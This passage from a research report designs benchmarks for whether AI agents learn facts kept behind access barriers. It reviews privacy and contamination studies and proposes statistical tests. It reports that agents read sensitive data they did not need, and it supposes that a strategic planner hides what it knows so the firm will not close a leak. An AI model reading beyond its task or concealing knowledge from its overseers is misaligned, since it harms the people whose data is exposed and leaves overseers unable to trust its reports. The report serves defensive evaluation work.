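| *The Claws in Plain Sight* | The agent | Whoever receives the tool call | A private value appears in the call |

These benchmarks still offer useful methods. A secret string gives a clear right answer, so nobody has to judge what counts as sensitive. But searching for exact matches isn't enough. Huang and colleagues examined 200 outputs by hand and found leaks in 100, including 12 that exact matching had missed.

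### Tests in which the model is the observer

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a model learns. The researchers wrote 1,182 cases in which an agent needs some of a person's data but can also get more. In one, a committee needs a scholarship report, and a spreadsheet with the same name contains details of psychiatric treatment. For each case, they decided in advance which data the task required, then checked whether any tool result contained sensitive data beyond that. After the task, they switched off the tools and asked the agent about the sensitive item.

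The table gives results for four of the ten agents, as percentages of all cases. All four models are now old.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 54.5 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Read sensitive data it did not need | 6.8 | 20.6 | 52.0 | 48.2 |
| Revealed the item when asked afterwards | 16.7 | 25.4 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| Read such data but never revealed it | 1.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
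| Revealed the item with no such reading detected | 11.3 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 11.8 |

The last row shows the risk of relying on questions alone. An agent may have worked the item out from data it was allowed to read, guessed it, or received it in a form that the detector missed. Zhang and colleagues don't establish which of these happened.

*PrivacyPeek* lets the agent open anything, so it measures how much unneeded data an agent reads when there is no barrier. A firm would need a different test to find out whether its labels work. The benchmark does show that instructions are a weak substitute for a barrier. Telling agents to avoid unneeded data reduced this reading, but all five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested this way still did more than half as much of it as before. Five of the ten agents disclosed more when the data contained confidentiality warnings, and only three disclosed less.

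People who test research agents on the web also want to keep the model from finding the answers, which are online for many public tests. Scale Labs named this problem search-time contamination after finding that agents retrieved material from Hugging Face, which hosts many test sets. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished pages that pointed to the benchmark, pages that contained the question, and pages that gave the answer.

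On the worst benchmark, the agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). Wang and colleagues report a separate score for 324 of these cases. The agent got 97.5% of them right, compared with 84.4% when it had found only pointers to the benchmark. The leak may not explain the whole difference, because the questions with answers online may also have been easier. The largest effect on an overall score was about 4%.

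Forecasting tests resemble the firm's problem even more because they include a barrier. To test a model on events that have already happened, researchers let it search only for pages from before the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked how well the date filters of two search engines exclude later material. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. For 41% and 55% of questions, respectively, the pages directly revealed the answer. Some old pages had been updated, and others displayed links to newer articles.

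The leaks also showed up in the forecasts, so they could be detected without asking the model whether it had seen the answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so perfect forecasts score 0 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean documents and 0.10 with documents that strongly hinted at the outcome or stated it.

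*OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found leaks in 137, or 1.37%. At that rate, if leaks are independent, an agent that reads 50 such results has about an even chance of seeing at least one leak.

### A proposed benchmark for barriers

The following design is this report's proposal, not a published benchmark. It combines the barrier from the forecasting tests with the follow-up questions from *PrivacyPeek*, and uses invented facts so that a model can't already know them.

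1. **Draw the facts at random for each run.** The signing limit could be 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 or 12,000 with equal probability, and the account number could be any six digits. *Era by Eon* (2026) offers a precedent. It hides facts in the systems of a simulated company and keeps the answer key out of the agents' reach, although its agents are meant to find the facts.
2. **Plant the facts behind the barrier and make the tools obey them.** If the limit appears only in a file, the benchmark will miss leaks through the order tool's replies.
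3. **Question the planner before and after the task.** The program should ask in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, because a question about the limit in the main conversation would tell the planner what to look for. If the planner does better than chance before it calls any tool, its instructions or the tool descriptions are probably leaking.
4. **Repeat the run with different facts and nothing else changed.** A planner that always answers 5,000 will be right in a quarter of runs without having learned anything. The control run shows whether its answers change with the facts.
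5. **Repeat it again with the barrier off.** If the planner can't answer the questions even with the manual in its context, the questions are no good.
6. **Include tasks that reward knowing the facts.** An urgent order that keeps getting stuck is one example.
7. **Test cooperative, curious and strategic models.** Telling a model to find the limit by any permitted means is a crude stand-in for a strategic one.
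8. **Report how many bits the planner learned next to the share of tasks it completed.** A planner that refuses every task learns nothing. In *PrivacyPeek*, the agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more data they didn't need, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

### Chance, bits and runs without a leak

With *m* equally likely facts, a planner that has learned nothing is right 1/*m* of the time. Suppose it learns the fact in a share *k* of runs and guesses in the rest. The share *p* of correct answers is then

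p = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four possible limits, 25% correct means the planner learned nothing, and 40% correct means it learned the limit in 20% of runs.

To express this in bits, let *x* be the planted fact and *a* the planner's answer. The information that the answers carry about the facts is

I = Σ P(x, a) log₂ [ P(x, a) / (P(x) P(a)) ]

The sum covers every combination of fact and answer. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, the results are:

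| Correct answers | Information in the answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 40% | 0.08 bits |
| 70% | 0.64 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

The first row may look odd, but a planner that is always wrong must have some information about which answer to avoid.

The 0.08 bits in the third row understate what the planner has learned, because its answers don't show when it is guessing. Asking it for a probability for each limit would be better. If the planner gives the true limit a probability of *q*, the run scores log₂(4*q*) bits. A planner that gives the true limit 100% in 20% of runs, and gives each limit 25% in the others, scores an average of 0.4 bits. Over many runs, the average score can't exceed the information in the planner's context, whatever probabilities the planner gives.

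Small samples make the first measure, *I*, too high. With 100 runs and four limits, a planner that knows nothing will appear to have learned roughly 0.065 bits, nearly as much as in the third row. The tester can estimate this error by shuffling the facts among the runs and recalculating *I*, then subtract the estimate from the original value.

Detecting rare leaks requires many runs. Suppose the planner never states the six-digit account number in 300 runs. A lucky guess is so unlikely that any correct answer would count as a leak. If the true leak rate were *q*, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%. The upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the limit after *n* runs with no leaks is about 3/*n*, so a firm that wants to rule out a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 runs without a leak.

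In *OracleProto*, people checked 1,000 of the 9,863 results that the automated auditor had passed and found no leaks. By the same rule, the leak rate among all 9,863 could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean the auditor missed about 30 leaks.

A question with four options is less sensitive. If the planner gets 75 of 300 answers right, its score is exactly chance, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which *Era by Eon* also uses) extends to 30.2%, so the planner could have learned the limit in about 7% of runs. The benchmark needs both kinds of fact because an account number makes rare copying detectable, while a limit can leak through approvals and refusals that would never reveal a six-digit number.

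These calculations treat the runs as independent samples of the work the assistant will do. Three hundred repetitions of one gasket order would be very weak evidence of how the assistant behaves with e-mail.

### Planners that do not say what they know

A planner may know the limit and not reveal it when asked. GPT-5.1 revealed nothing in 18.5% of the *PrivacyPeek* cases in which it had read unneeded sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to privacy training, which is harmless, but a strategic planner could hide what it knows because admitting it might lead the firm to close the leak. If it answers at random, its answers will look exactly like those of a planner that knows nothing.

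Questions can also miss knowledge that a model isn't hiding. Tests of unlearning usually consist of one question and one answer. *K-Bench* (2026) found that passing such a test doesn't carry over to the same model working as an agent, and that none of the published unlearning methods it evaluated closed the gap.

The benchmark should therefore score behavior too. Suppose that 30% of the planner's orders total between 4,750 and 5,000 when the limit is 5,000, but only 6% do when the limit is 8,000. That would be good evidence that the planner has learned something about the limit, regardless of what it says.

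To catch behavior that nobody thought to count, the tester could give a separate model everything the planner wrote during the task and have it guess the planted limit. If it does better than chance on runs it has not seen, the planner's context must have contained information about the limit. The separate model should not see the tools' replies or the values the program filled in. Otherwise, if a script ordered one less than a hidden limit, the order would reveal the limit even if the planner never learned it.

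A tester can also search the planner's context directly. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* does something similar for test answers. It has a model grade each transcript from 0 (no sign of access to forbidden information) to 2 (clear access), and access can count even if the agent ignored what it found. Each method has a different weakness:

| Method | Finds | Misses |
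|---|---|---|
| Searching the context | Copied facts, even if the planner never uses them | Facts that the planner worked out from errors or refusals |
| Asking questions | Facts that the planner worked out | Facts that it conceals |
| Scoring behavior | Concealed facts that affect what it does | Facts that it has not used yet |

### Why a low score is weaker than a proof

Shim and colleagues tested a defense that instructs an assistant to verify who is asking and wait for the owner's consent. It leaked only 1.9–3.0% of private items under the attacks that its designers' search had found. Under three new attacks, including the request to delete false records, the same defense leaked 43.8–75.6%. A barrier that has held against today's planners could also fail when a stronger planner finds a route that nobody tested.

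A noninterference proof covers even routes that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions are true. The benchmark can test some of those assumptions, such as whether sources are labeled correctly and whether tool descriptions are free of barred facts. Shim and colleagues prove that their own defense, FlowSeal, keeps protected records from reaching an unauthorized person unless a language model wrongly approves the text, but tests are needed to estimate how often that happens. In their main tests, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked.

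A high score is easier to interpret. If the planner states a random six-digit account number that appeared only in the manual, the barrier has failed, and the firm can search the log to find where the number got through.
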